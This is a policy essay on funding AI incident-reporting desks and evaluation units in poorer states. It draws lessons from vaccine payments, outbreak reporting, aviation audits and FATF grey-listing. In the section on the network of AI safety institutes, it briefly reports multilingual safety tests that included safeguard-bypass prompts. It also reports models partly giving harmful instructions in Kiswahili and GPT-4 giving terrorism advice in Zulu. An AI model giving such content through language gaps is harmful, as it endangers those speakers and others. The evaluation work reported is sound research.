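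The board agreed to a pilot in 2010 but dropped the separate scheme a year later, according to Gavi (2012). Instead, it divided its grants for health systems into fixed and performance-based parts. By 2014, countries had to meet their targets and pass checks against WHO and UNICEF estimates, independent data assessments and regular household surveys. Fan and McQueston (2014) welcomed the change in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* and noted that independent verification in a World Bank programme had not been very expensive.

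Despite better rules, the new payments came late and the data still contained errors. Gavi's *Deep dives* reports that Tanzania qualified for $4 million between 2015 and 2017 but had received only $800,000 by June 2018. That money arrived in December 2017 as a reward for work done in 2014. In 2017, 45% of Tanzania's districts recorded coverage above 100%, probably because their population figures were wrong. Officials there said the scheme motivated them anyway, but a small AI office could not hire anyone on the promise of money three years later.

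### When reporting is costly

High vaccination figures make a government look good, but reporting an outbreak makes it look bad and may lead other countries to stop trade or travel.

On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced a new coronavirus variant, which WHO soon named Omicron. Britain banned flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours the next day, and the United States and the European Union quickly imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its advanced genetic sequencing. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached the Netherlands before South Africa announced it. Britain and the United States lifted their bans in December, but by then southern Africa had lost much of its peak tourist season.

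South Africa reported in spite of the risk, so its experience does not prove that bans stop countries from reporting. Proving that would require finding countries that stayed silent, which is hard to do.

Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled the choice of a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. If it reports, it gets medical help and loses trade. If it stays silent, others may find out anyway. In simplified form, the government reports when:

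help + (chance of discovery × loss if discovered) ≥ loss from reporting

Suppose that reporting an outbreak would cost a country $50 million in trade and bring $10 million in help. Concealing it would cost $80 million if discovered, and the chance of discovery is 30%. The help and the avoided expected cost of concealment add up to $34 million, less than the lost trade, so the government stays silent. If journalists and foreign doctors raise the chance of discovery to 60%, the total rises to $58 million and the government reports. Malani and Laxminarayan therefore regard informal surveillance, such as press reports, as an important way for outbreaks to become public.

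They also found that some sanctions encourage reporting. If trading partners already avoid a silent country because they suspect a hidden outbreak, silence protects less trade. In the example, a $25 million loss from suspicion would be enough to make reporting the better choice at the original 30% chance of discovery. But the suspicion also hurts healthy countries.

Better detection may not increase reporting of outbreaks, because other countries take a report more seriously if it comes from a good laboratory and so impose heavier sanctions. Similarly, giving poorer states AI evaluation units may not lead them to disclose more.

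Evidence from real outbreaks fits the model. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the Mecca pilgrimage in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported cases. After a large epidemic in 1996, an international scheme began supplying vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and some countries that had not been reporting started to do so. The vaccine may not explain all of the increase in reporting, because the amount of disease also changed over these years and the 1996 epidemic itself drew attention to meningitis.

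### Paying farmers for culled birds

A farmer whose chickens fall ill with bird flu faces a similar choice, because officials will kill the whole flock if he reports it. Suppose a healthy bird is worth $5 and he could sell his birds for $3 each before anyone notices they are sick. He does better by selling if the government pays $2 a bird in compensation, and better by reporting if it pays $4. If it pays more than $5, he might profit from infecting his own flock.

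The World Bank and three other international organisations reviewed such schemes in *Enhancing Control of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Developing Countries through Compensation* (2006). They recommended paying 75% to 90% of a bird's market value, and never less than half or more than all of it. They also stressed the need to pay quickly, since poor households may not be able to wait months for the money. Officials in several countries had seen farmers hide or sell sick birds when compensation was low or late, but these were field observations without comparison groups.

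*Animal Disease Incidence and Indemnity Eradication Programs* (Kuchler and Hamm, 2000) provides stronger evidence on payment levels. It examined four decades of American payments for sheep with scrapie, a fatal brain disease, and found that farmers presented more infected animals when the payment was high relative to the market price. Some of the increase may have come from better reporting and some from farmers taking less care to keep the disease out, but it is not possible to separate the two using only the number of animals presented.

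American bird flu rules discourage late reporting by compensating farmers only for birds that are still alive when officials count the flock, so they lose money each day they wait to report.

Compensating a state for what it loses by reporting an AI failure would be much harder. Chickens have a market price, but nobody can observe how much investment a country would have attracted if it had not reported the failure. If a government expected to lose $5 million in investment and tourism by disclosing a failure, full compensation would also be far more than a funder would pay for one report. The meningitis scheme suggests the cheaper approach of sending help that the state can get only by reporting. After a failure in a hospital's AI system, for example, a funder could provide investigators and pay for a temporary replacement. It could also publish the technical fault without naming the country,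 unless people there needed a warning.

### What to pay for in AI incident reporting

Paying states for each incident they report would repeat Gavi's mistake in a worse form, because incidents are less clearly defined than vaccinations, and almost any complaint about a chatbot could count as one. Rewarding states for having few incidents would be just as bad, because the easiest way to qualify would be to record none.

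Two hypothetical states each have 100 real incidents a year. State A's diligent desk learns of 60 and files them all. State B's desk learns of 15 and files whatever reports pay the most. All figures are illustrative. The last three rules each pay at most $120,000, the yearly cost of the desk in the earlier example.

| What the funder pays for | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 per report | 60 reports: $60,000 | 15 incidents and 135 trivial complaints: $150,000 |
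| $120,000, minus $1,000 per report | 60 reports: $60,000 | No reports: $120,000 |
| $6,000 for each of 20 disguised test reports handled correctly | 18 handled: $108,000 | 4 handled: $24,000 |
| $6,000 for each of 20 sampled incidents that the desk had recorded on time | 12 recorded: $72,000 | 3 recorded: $18,000 |
| $3,000 for each repair or public warning that an auditor confirms, up to 40 | 30 confirmed: $90,000 | 5 confirmed: $15,000 |

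Under the first two rules, State B earns more than State A even though it does less. With the same 100 incidents, State B also looks like the most dangerous country under one rule and the safest under the other. State A looks the same under both because it reports what it finds.

The funder writes the test reports, so it knows how many the desk should have received, something it can never know for real incidents. But test reports embarrass no one, so a government could handle all 20 well and still hide a failure of its own welfare system.

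Auditors can better check for concealment by sampling incidents from press reports and from complaints to hospitals, banks and consumer agencies. This is the AI counterpart of Gavi's household surveys and has similar limits. Auditors cannot sample incidents that nobody outside the government noticed, and a state that controls its press can keep the sample small.

Small samples also make the payment unpredictable. If State A records 60% of all incidents, a random sample of 20 could easily include between 8 and 16 that it recorded, so the same work could earn from $48,000 to $96,000. With a sample of 100 and the same maximum payment, the range narrows to roughly $60,000 to $84,000. A funder that can't afford a larger sample could pay in broad bands or average the results over several years.

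Paying for confirmed follow-up best serves the purpose of the reports, because a report protects people only if it leads to a repair or warning. However, it encourages the desk to choose easy repairs over important ones. It also pays more to states with more incidents to follow up, so it should probably be a small part of the total payment.

A state that earned only $18,000 or $24,000 could not pay for a desk that costs $120,000, and its results the next year would probably be worse. Gavi's staff recognised this problem in 2010 and proposed combining a fixed payment with the bonus. An AI funder could guarantee $80,000 a year for the first two years and tie only the remaining $40,000 to test reports and samples. After that, the state would have to pass a minimum number of tests to keep the fixed payment.

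The two checks together also help the funder decide how to respond to a poor result. A desk that fails both probably needs staff and training. If a desk handles 18 of 20 test reports correctly but has recorded only 3 of 20 real incidents, the government may be holding the rest back, or hospitals and companies may not be sending them in. Auditors can find out which by asking the hospitals whether they reported the missing cases.

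## Building lasting capacity in states

An incident-reporting desk that mishandles its test reports probably needs trained staff more than another payment. Capacity building can provide those staff, but it takes years, and a funder can easily mistake its outward signs for results.

If an AI system in a public hospital tells a nurse to give twice the safe dose of a drug, the nurse has to know where to report it. The official who receives the report must be able to tell a fault in the model from a typing error, and must still hold the job when the supplier replies three months later. The official also needs legal authority to demand the supplier's logs and to stop the hospital from using the system. Someone needs access to the model to test whether the fault recurs. The national budget has to fund all this, or the reporting office will close when donor funding ends.

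Kenya has gone further than most African countries but still lacks some of these things. The International Science Council (2026) notes that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, which may be of little use if a wrong dose involves no misuse of personal data. Most of the country's AI research money comes from foreign grants and multinational companies.

Access to models is a problem almost everywhere. Dias, in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, puts the cost of reaching closed models through their developers' interfaces at thousands of dollars, and these interfaces show only inputs and outputs. Richer countries' AI safety institutes can sometimes test a model before release, but they do so under voluntary arrangements with developers, as Orembo (2026) notes in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. Developers have little commercial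 reason to offer small countries the same arrangements.

Computing power may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. One, by the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI, needed only about 20 hours of processing on advanced chips. Another, a Spanish-led study of AI for fetal ultrasound, ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but their staff did not design the evaluation or analyse the results. They lacked expertise and a say in the project, which more computing power would not have provided.

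All 12 projects relied on grants, credits or other temporary resources. None had a permanent team, its own computing power and a mandate lasting several years, so much of the ability to test could disappear when each project ended.

### Offices that exist only on paper

Paper adoption means having the form of a practice, such as a policy, an office or a filed report, without the practice itself. *Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) calls this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless snakes that have evolved the colours of venomous ones. The book explains that it is so common because a weak agency can survive by looking like a strong one.

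Donors encourage states to copy foreign institutions because, from abroad, they can see a new law or organisation chart but can't easily tell whether officials use it. Uganda's anti-corruption laws, for example, scored 99 out of 100 in an index by Global Integrity, which found a very wide gap between the laws and practice. Ministers also get credit at once for copying a respected foreign agency, but get the blame if they try something unfamiliar and it fails.

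Andrews and colleagues also warn against giving a new organisation more work than it can handle. If a donor asks an office of three people to test frontier models for bioweapons risk, the office will probably hire a consultant or produce an uninformative report. They recommend starting with a problem that local officials already want to solve, trying a small remedy, and adjusting it in light of the results. The formal structure can come later. For AI, that might mean testing one hospital's triage system before founding an institute.

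Their argument rests mostly on case studies. An empty office is also not always a failure, since it may already have the legal powers it will need when money and staff arrive. But a funder needs to tell an office that is growing from one that is only for show, and two long-running health programmes illustrate how difficult that is.

### Joining the world's drug-safety system

WHO began its Programme for International Drug Monitoring with ten countries in 1968, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. A country that wants to join must name a national centre and run a system through which health workers can report suspected side effects. It must also show that it can send usable reports to the shared database, VigiBase, usually by submitting a sample of at least 20. Until it meets these requirements, it can be an associate member.

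The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, runs the technical side. It offers national centres software for collecting and managing reports, access to the pooled data, and courses on recognising new dangers in that data. A small country therefore doesn't have to build its own database, and can check whether a reaction its doctors have seen twice has been reported 200 times elsewhere.

Membership grew quickly, and by the early 2020s more than 150 countries were full members, but reporting did not grow in proportion. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Africa* (Ampadu, Hoekman and colleagues, 2016) found that African membership rose from two countries in 1992 to 35 in 2015. Over that period African countries sent 103,499 reports, or roughly 3,000 per member. This was 0.88% of the world total, although the continent had about 16% of the world's people.

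*Global Patterns of Adverse Drug Reactions Over a Decade* (Aagaard, Strandell and colleagues, 2012), an earlier analysis of VigiBase, found a similar gap by income. It put the annual number of reports per million people at 3 to 613 in high-income countries and 0 to 21 in low-income ones. Some of the difference arises because low-income countries use less medicine and have fewer doctors to notice reactions. Still, a country that sends no reports has at most adopted drug monitoring formally, without putting it into practice.

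The share of reports is a harsh measure because a few rich countries send so many that Africa's share could fall even as its reporting improved. It also leaves out what a national centre does at home. A centre that receives 50 reports and withdraws a contaminated syrup has done its job. The entry test has a more basic weakness, since 20 reports show that a centre can report but not that it will continue. An AI programme with a similar test should repeat it every year.

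### Scoring countries on epidemic preparedness

Since 2007, international rules have required nearly every state to be able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. States at first assessed themselves, but the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 showed how unreliable those assessments could be. In 2016, WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside evaluators check a state's self-assessment.

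Taking part is voluntary. A government first scores itself in 19 areas, such as laboratories, surveillance and trained staff. A team of foreign experts then visits for about a week, questions officials and inspects some sites. The two sides agree on a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) for each indicator, and WHO publishes the report. The government is supposed to turn the findings into a national plan with cost estimates. A low score brings no penalty, unlike a failed aviation audit, which can lead to a country losing access to foreign markets.

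More than 100 countries had taken part within a few years, but money for the resulting plans was scarce. The Pandemic Fund, which opened at the World Bank in 2022, was meant to supply some of it. It pays for surveillance, laboratories and health workers, and expects applicants to show how a project would fill gaps found by such evaluations. Applicants in its first round requested more than $2.5 billion, but it could grant only $338 million. Over its first two rounds it awarded $885 million for 47 projects in 75 countries. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international finance.

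Nigeria's overall score rose from 39% in 2017 to 54% in 2023. During that period, it gave its disease control centre a legal basis, received World Bank money and went through the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody can say how much of the gain came from outside support, because there is no way to observe how Nigeria would have scored without it. Governments also negotiate their own scores, and the Pandemic Fund uses those scores to track its results. A government that wants a grant therefore has a reason to accept a low score before the project and argue for a high one afterwards.

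Preparedness scores predicted countries' COVID-19 outcomes poorly. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that the scores did not correlate with how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died. A larger study in *The Lancet* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for factors such as age. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores, including those from the Joint External Evaluation, and rates of infection or of death among the infected. Higher trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates.

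A partial rebuttal to these results is that well-prepared countries find and count more of their dead, which makes them look worse. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for under-reporting and age, and found that countries with higher scores on a different measure, the Global Health Security Index, had lower excess mortality. Some of these researchers had helped to produce that index. Nobody seems to have shown that Joint External Evaluation scores predict lower excess mortality after similar corrections.

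The evaluations may still accurately measure what they cover. They record whether a laboratory can identify a virus, which is useful, but not whether a president will act on its findings. An AI evaluation unit could similarly score 5 for its tests while the health ministry ignored the results when buying systems. Assessors could look for cases in which a test result changed a purchase or led to a withdrawal, since even one would be more informative than many scores.

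### When donors leave

Both programmes lost support in 2025. The United States, long the largest donor to global health, dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and in January 2026 completed its withdrawal from WHO. Britain, Germany and France also reduced aid. WHO set its budget for 2026–2027 at $4.2 billion, 21% below its original proposal, and cut its staff. One of the projects that ended with USAID had helped regulators in Africa and Asia set up drug-safety systems.

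The Uppsala centre was better protected because it earns most of its income by selling drug companies a standard dictionary of medicines. The shared database and software therefore remained, but many national centres lost a source of training and advice. The full effect on preparedness scores will appear slowly because countries repeat the evaluation only every four or five years.

A funder of AI incident desks could plan to phase out its support. It might pay all the salaries in the first year and 20 percentage points less each year after that, so that the national budget covers them fully from the sixth year on. If the finance ministry refuses to pay its first 20%, the funder learns after one year that the desk is unlikely to last.

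### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest AI counterpart to these health programmes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs.

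Kenya is the network's only African member, but whether it has an AI safety institute depends on what counts as one. Segun and colleagues found no AI safety institute in Africa in 2025, though Kenya had already joined the network. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) even refers to Africa's exclusion from the network. Adan and colleagues do count a Kenyan institute, with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no public record that it has its own computing power.

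The second of the network's three published joint tests, in February 2025, shows how institutes shared the work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations.

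Singapore's institute then ran the prompts through both models in every language. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people from the participating institutes judged the answers again in their own languages. Australia and Japan also ran independent tests in one language each.

Both models were somewhat less safe outside English, generally by no more than 10 to 15 percentage points. In Kiswahili and several other languages, a model sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Invented or garbled answers were more common in Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. These results are only indicative, because the institutes ran most of the tests only once and few people checked each language.

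The participants learned more about testing than about the two models. Literal translation didn't work well. For example, an English name in a Kiswahili prompt can change how the model responds. The AI judge was useful for a first pass but missed subtler harms. Human judges were inconsistent, and some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The institutes had to discuss what "acceptable" meant and add a category for answers that fitted neither label.

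In July 2025 the network tested AI agents. Kenya's researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and wrote the Kiswahili section of the joint report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Apart from Kenya and the two leaders, Singapore and the United Kingdom, only one institute contributed new tasks. Kenya's larger role is evidence of changed practice, since five months earlier its researchers had mainly judged and analysed answers to questions written by others.

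This evidence is limited. Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in all three exercises and found no record that Kenya ran a model. The lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice those errors had the least control over the judges.

Canada has no documented model runs either, so poverty doesn't fully explain this division of labour. Either country may have preferred its role, and the published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Adan and colleagues therefore suggest conditions for the next exercise that outsiders could check: every participant would get direct access to the models, lead at least one strand of testing, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the tools. Kenya would have gained lasting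 capacity if it could repeat the fraud tests on next year's models without asking Singapore.

### Other offers of help

Britain and Canada fund an African hub on AI safety at the University of Cape Town through a joint programme called AI for Development. A university can do research and train people whom governments may later hire, but it has no power to make a company hand over logs. The hub launched in 2025, and evidence that it has changed practice would be the number of its trainees who test AI systems for an African regulator a few years later.

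The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which research and civil society groups launched in New Delhi in February 2026, starts from the assumption that many countries won't have a safety institute soon. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, for use in an incident database
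- guidelines for public procurement
- methods of evaluation, beginning with effects on jobs
- tests of health information systems

These were plans at the launch. The procurement project seems most likely to change what governments do, because a government can refuse to buy an untested system without passing a new law. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, one of the founding institutions, warned at the same event that several such networks were starting at once and should avoid competing. Belonging to four networks could take up much of the time that a ministry with two AI specialists has for testing.

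In 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on AI capacity building and announced training workshops for developing countries. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. These are activities, and workshop attendance does not show that participants went on to test AI systems. China's open-weight models may have done more for evaluation so far, because a ministry can run them on its own machines without the developer's permission.

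*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), written at Fudan University in Shanghai, sets a stricter standard for all such offers. Cai and Guan argue that inclusion means enabling countries to "genuinely evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets, and access computing power", and that taking part in discussions is not enough. They also want contracts that don't tie a country to one supplier, a condition that would apply equally to Chinese and American suppliers.

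The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a brief on capacity building in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel thinks that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and that data and the rules for handling it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that test questions written with native speakers let a country see how a system performs in its own languages. These questions suit a small budget because the country can reuse them to test every new model.

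A UN-supported network launched in July now has 27 centres in five regions, and the Kenyan university JKUAT is among its founders. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for help in testing AI safety in local conditions. The closing statement contained no firm funding and named no donors for the proposed UN fund, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The brief and the network are too new to have changed much, and neither gives governments money to hire staff.

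### A national, regional or borrowed evaluation

A state can build its own evaluation unit, share one with its neighbours, or rely on another country's results. The costs in the table are illustrative. The national unit costs the same as the evaluation unit in the earlier example, before subtracting what the state already pays for. Ten states split the shared unit's cost of $1.5 million a year, and each also pays $40,000 for an official who sends the unit cases and acts on the results. A state that relies on foreign evaluations needs such an official too.

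| | National unit | Unit shared by ten states | Another country's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost per state | $650,000 | $190,000 | $40,000 |
| Staff | A small team, badly hurt if two people leave | A larger team with room for specialists | One official who can read a technical report |
| Local languages | Whichever the state chooses | Widely shared ones first | Few or none |
| Who chooses the tests | The state | Ten states, by agreement | A foreign institute |
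| Power to act on results | National law | Still national law | Still national law |

Wiaterek and colleagues favour a regional task force under the Africa AI Council, which African governments endorsed in 2025. Orembo proposes a regional institute working through the African Union. Both argue that few countries could find the necessary experts on their own. A shared arrangement would cost $1.9 million a year, compared with $6.5 million for ten national units.

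Regional bodies are slow to set up, however. African governments adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, but the agency didn't get its first director until 2025. Members may also fall behind on their payments or quarrel over whose systems to test first. In 2013, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing new medicines together through a lighter arrangement called ZaZiBoNa. Their regulators share the technical work, but each country decides for itself whether to approve a drug. AI evaluators could start the same way, without a treaty or headquarters.

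Relying on other countries' testing is the cheapest option and is reasonable for some risks. If British testers find that a model helps people make a biological weapon, it will do so in Malawi too. But their results are little help in judging whether the model understands a patient speaking Chichewa. At the New Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a woman whose "waters have broken", which speakers of some local languages describe as "thrown away water". A system that takes the phrase literally could miss an emergency.

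A state could fill that gap without building a whole unit. If translating and checking one prompt takes ten minutes and judging an answer takes three, the 699 prompts of the joint exercise, with answers from two models, would take about 186 hours, less than five weeks of one person's time. Writing new prompts for local conditions would take longer. Dias describes how evaluators in India adapted a standard test for social bias, which did not cover caste. Before they could start, they had to review every question template, drop or add some, have people check that they made sense in India, translate them into seven languages and devise new measures.

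Most small states should probably rely first on foreign institutes to test for dangerous capabilities, then test a few important systems themselves in local languages, and then join a regional unit if one proves effective. A country with many developers and a large public sector, such as Nigeria or India, has more reason to build its own institute.

### Whose risks get tested

Some critics think that such programmes build capacity for the wrong task. Orembo distinguishes risks that come from what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, from risks that come from where people use it, such as credit scoring that shuts out informal workers or automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms. She argues that if outside funders and the richer institutes set the agenda, their tests will keep missing the harms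 that Africans already experience.

Some evidence supports the critics. Adan and colleagues examined three African language-safety projects, and only one, Kenya's work on fraud, introduced risks defined from African conditions. The UN panel has reported machine translations that changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides", an error that a test for bioweapons knowledge would not reveal. McNeil (2026) takes the objection further in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, arguing that UN capacity building depends so heavily on private investment that it may deepen poorer countries' reliance on the same few companies.

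The usual reply is that shared methods can cover both kinds of risk. The network's guidance on defining an objective, logging runs and comparing results applies to a chatbot that advises on drug doses as well as to a hacking agent. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, suggests linking the institutes with the UN panel so that more of the world helps decide what the institutes measure. The French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform, according to a summary in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That advice also leaves open the choice of what to measure, since a health ministry's answer will differ from an intelligence agency's.

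Wiaterek and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when people asked in Zulu. A gap in one language's safeguards endangers the people who speak it, and anyone abroad can exploit it with translation software. Frontier institutes therefore have a self-interested reason to pay for tests in African languages.

The reply is weaker on control. The joint exercise included Kenya's fraud tasks, but others decided how to score them. A shared method also favours harms that can be tested with a prompt and an answer. Evaluators can test whether a chatbot gives the right dose in Kiswahili, but no set of prompts will reveal that a welfare office has no appeals process. That sort of failure is discovered when somebody who lost a benefit can report it to an office with the power to investigate. A funder who takes Orembo's criticism seriously might therefore pay for the incident desk before the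 testing laboratory.

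## Assistance backed by loss of market access

Aviation and banking authorities can back their findings with a penalty, unlike WHO's preparedness evaluators. When auditors find a gap, the state is offered help to close it and can lose access to foreign markets if it doesn't. This combination can work on states that lack the means or the will to comply. The ozone treaty combined aid with trade limits in much the same way.

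### How an aviation audit leads to a downgrade

Each country has an authority that licenses pilots, inspects aircraft and certifies airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for this work, audits the authorities rather than the airlines. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, auditors used a list of 790 questions between 2022 and 2024 and marked each applicable one satisfactory or not:

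score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 532 satisfactory answers to 760 applicable questions would score 70%. ICAO publishes the scores. To improve its score, a state must correct each fault and send evidence, which ICAO checks from its headquarters or by sending a team. ICAO and its partners offer training and advice. A state with too few inspectors can also delegate some tasks to a regional body, though it remains responsible for the results.

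In the worst cases ICAO declares a "significant safety concern", which means that the state's oversight is insufficient, not necessarily that any airline is at fault (ICAO, *Safety Audit Results*). At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025).

ICAO's members can close their markets to foreign airlines, a power ICAO itself lacks. After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the FAA began to check whether other countries' aviation authorities met ICAO's standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) explains that the agency assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or carry an American airline's code on their flights. It puts countries that meet the standards in Category 1 and those that lack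 the necessary laws, staff, records or inspections in Category 2. Airlines from Category 2 countries can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines can no longer sell seats on those flights under their own codes.

Since 2006 the European Union has kept a list of airlines banned from its airspace, which can include every airline that a country certifies. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and removed the last of them from the list in 2018.

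The FAA offers help along with the penalty. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, it said in *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* that it was ready to provide expertise and resources. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) added more contact with foreign authorities before and after each assessment, which gives a willing government a better chance of avoiding a downgrade.

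### Thailand from 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found serious weaknesses in how its aviation department certified airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and in June ICAO published a significant safety concern. The government replaced the department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), that October. The European Union's aviation safety agency and the consulting arm of Britain's regulator sent experts, who helped CAAT train inspectors and recertify the airlines one by one. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

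American approval took much longer. The FAA put Thailand in Category 2 in December 2015, partly because it had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). A new FAA assessment in November 2024 produced 36 findings, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). CAAT followed a corrective action plan, and officials held final talks with the FAA on 10–12 March 2025, according to Thailand's Public Relations Department's *Thailand's Aviation Safety Standard Status Has Been Upgraded*. The FAA restored Category 1 on 22 April.

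United Airlines returned to Bangkok that October after more than 11 years. CAAT (2025) attributes the return to the restored rating, but the Category 2 rating had never prevented American airlines from flying to Thailand, so United may have had other reasons.

Thailand satisfied ICAO before the FAA, possibly because its airlines had more business to lose in Asia than in the United States. They depended on passengers from Japan and South Korea, whereas Thai Airways had ended its last American route a few weeks before the FAA's downgrade. Mexican airlines do a lot of business in the United States, and Mexico regained Category 1 in September 2023, after 28 months. Both cases fit the idea that states repair faults faster when the market matters more to them. But ICAO's concern covered a narrower set of faults than the FAA's rating, the pandemic caused delays, and two countries are too few to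 confirm the idea.

Some countries stay in Category 2 for years. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed Bangladesh and a group of six small Eastern Caribbean states in that category in April 2025.

### What the audit scores show

Among 159 states, the average score rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. The score for qualified technical staff rose most, from 48.5% to 63.2%, which is encouraging because trained inspectors are hard to fake. Of the 89 scores that changed between one audit and the next, 50 rose by an average of 20.8 points and 39 fell by an average of 15.3. ICAO attributes the net gain to its audits. The falls suggest that states can lose capacity quickly, for example when inspectors leave for better-paid jobs with airlines.

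Laws were easier to adopt than to enforce. In Western and Central Africa, the average score for aviation legislation reached 82.6% in 2024, but the score for resolving safety problems was 35.7%. Because ICAO scores the two separately, it is easier to see where states have adopted laws without enforcing them than it would be from a single national rating. An AI audit could similarly score a state's incident-reporting law separately from its handling of reports.

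A state can also delay the audit. States postponed ten of ICAO's safety activities between 2022 and 2024, and asked to postpone about 30% of its separate security audits. Six states, including Somalia and South Sudan, have never had a safety audit.

No study seems to have separated the effect of assistance from that of the threat of losing market access. States in trouble usually get both, and those that work hardest to regain access may also attract the most help. A researcher could compare assisted states whose airlines want to fly to the United States with assisted states whose airlines do not, although the second group would be poorer and have fewer flights to oversee.

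### How countries get on and off the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) uses a similar threat against countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created the FATF, which has 39 member countries, but most others have promised through regional bodies to follow its standards.

Evaluators review a country's laws and how well they work, then publish a report. A country with serious gaps gets time to fix them. If it makes too little progress, the FATF puts it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and agrees an action plan with its government. The IMF, the World Bank and other bodies may help the country make the changes. South Africa received a poor evaluation in 2021 and went on the grey list in February 2023 with 22 actions to complete. It came off the list in October 2025, after a visit by FATF assessors.

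Banks decide whether to delay payments, ask more questions or drop customers in listed countries. The listing itself does not ban any transactions. A separate blacklist, for countries that do not cooperate, can lead to formal countermeasures.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, the year before the current listing system began, and that more than 100 had them about six years later. She said that banks in listed countries lobbied their own governments for stricter rules, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, remittance companies also pressed for change.

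### What listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country is gray-listed. The estimate uses quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a statistical method that selects which other influences on capital flows to control for. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, such as bank loans, all fell.

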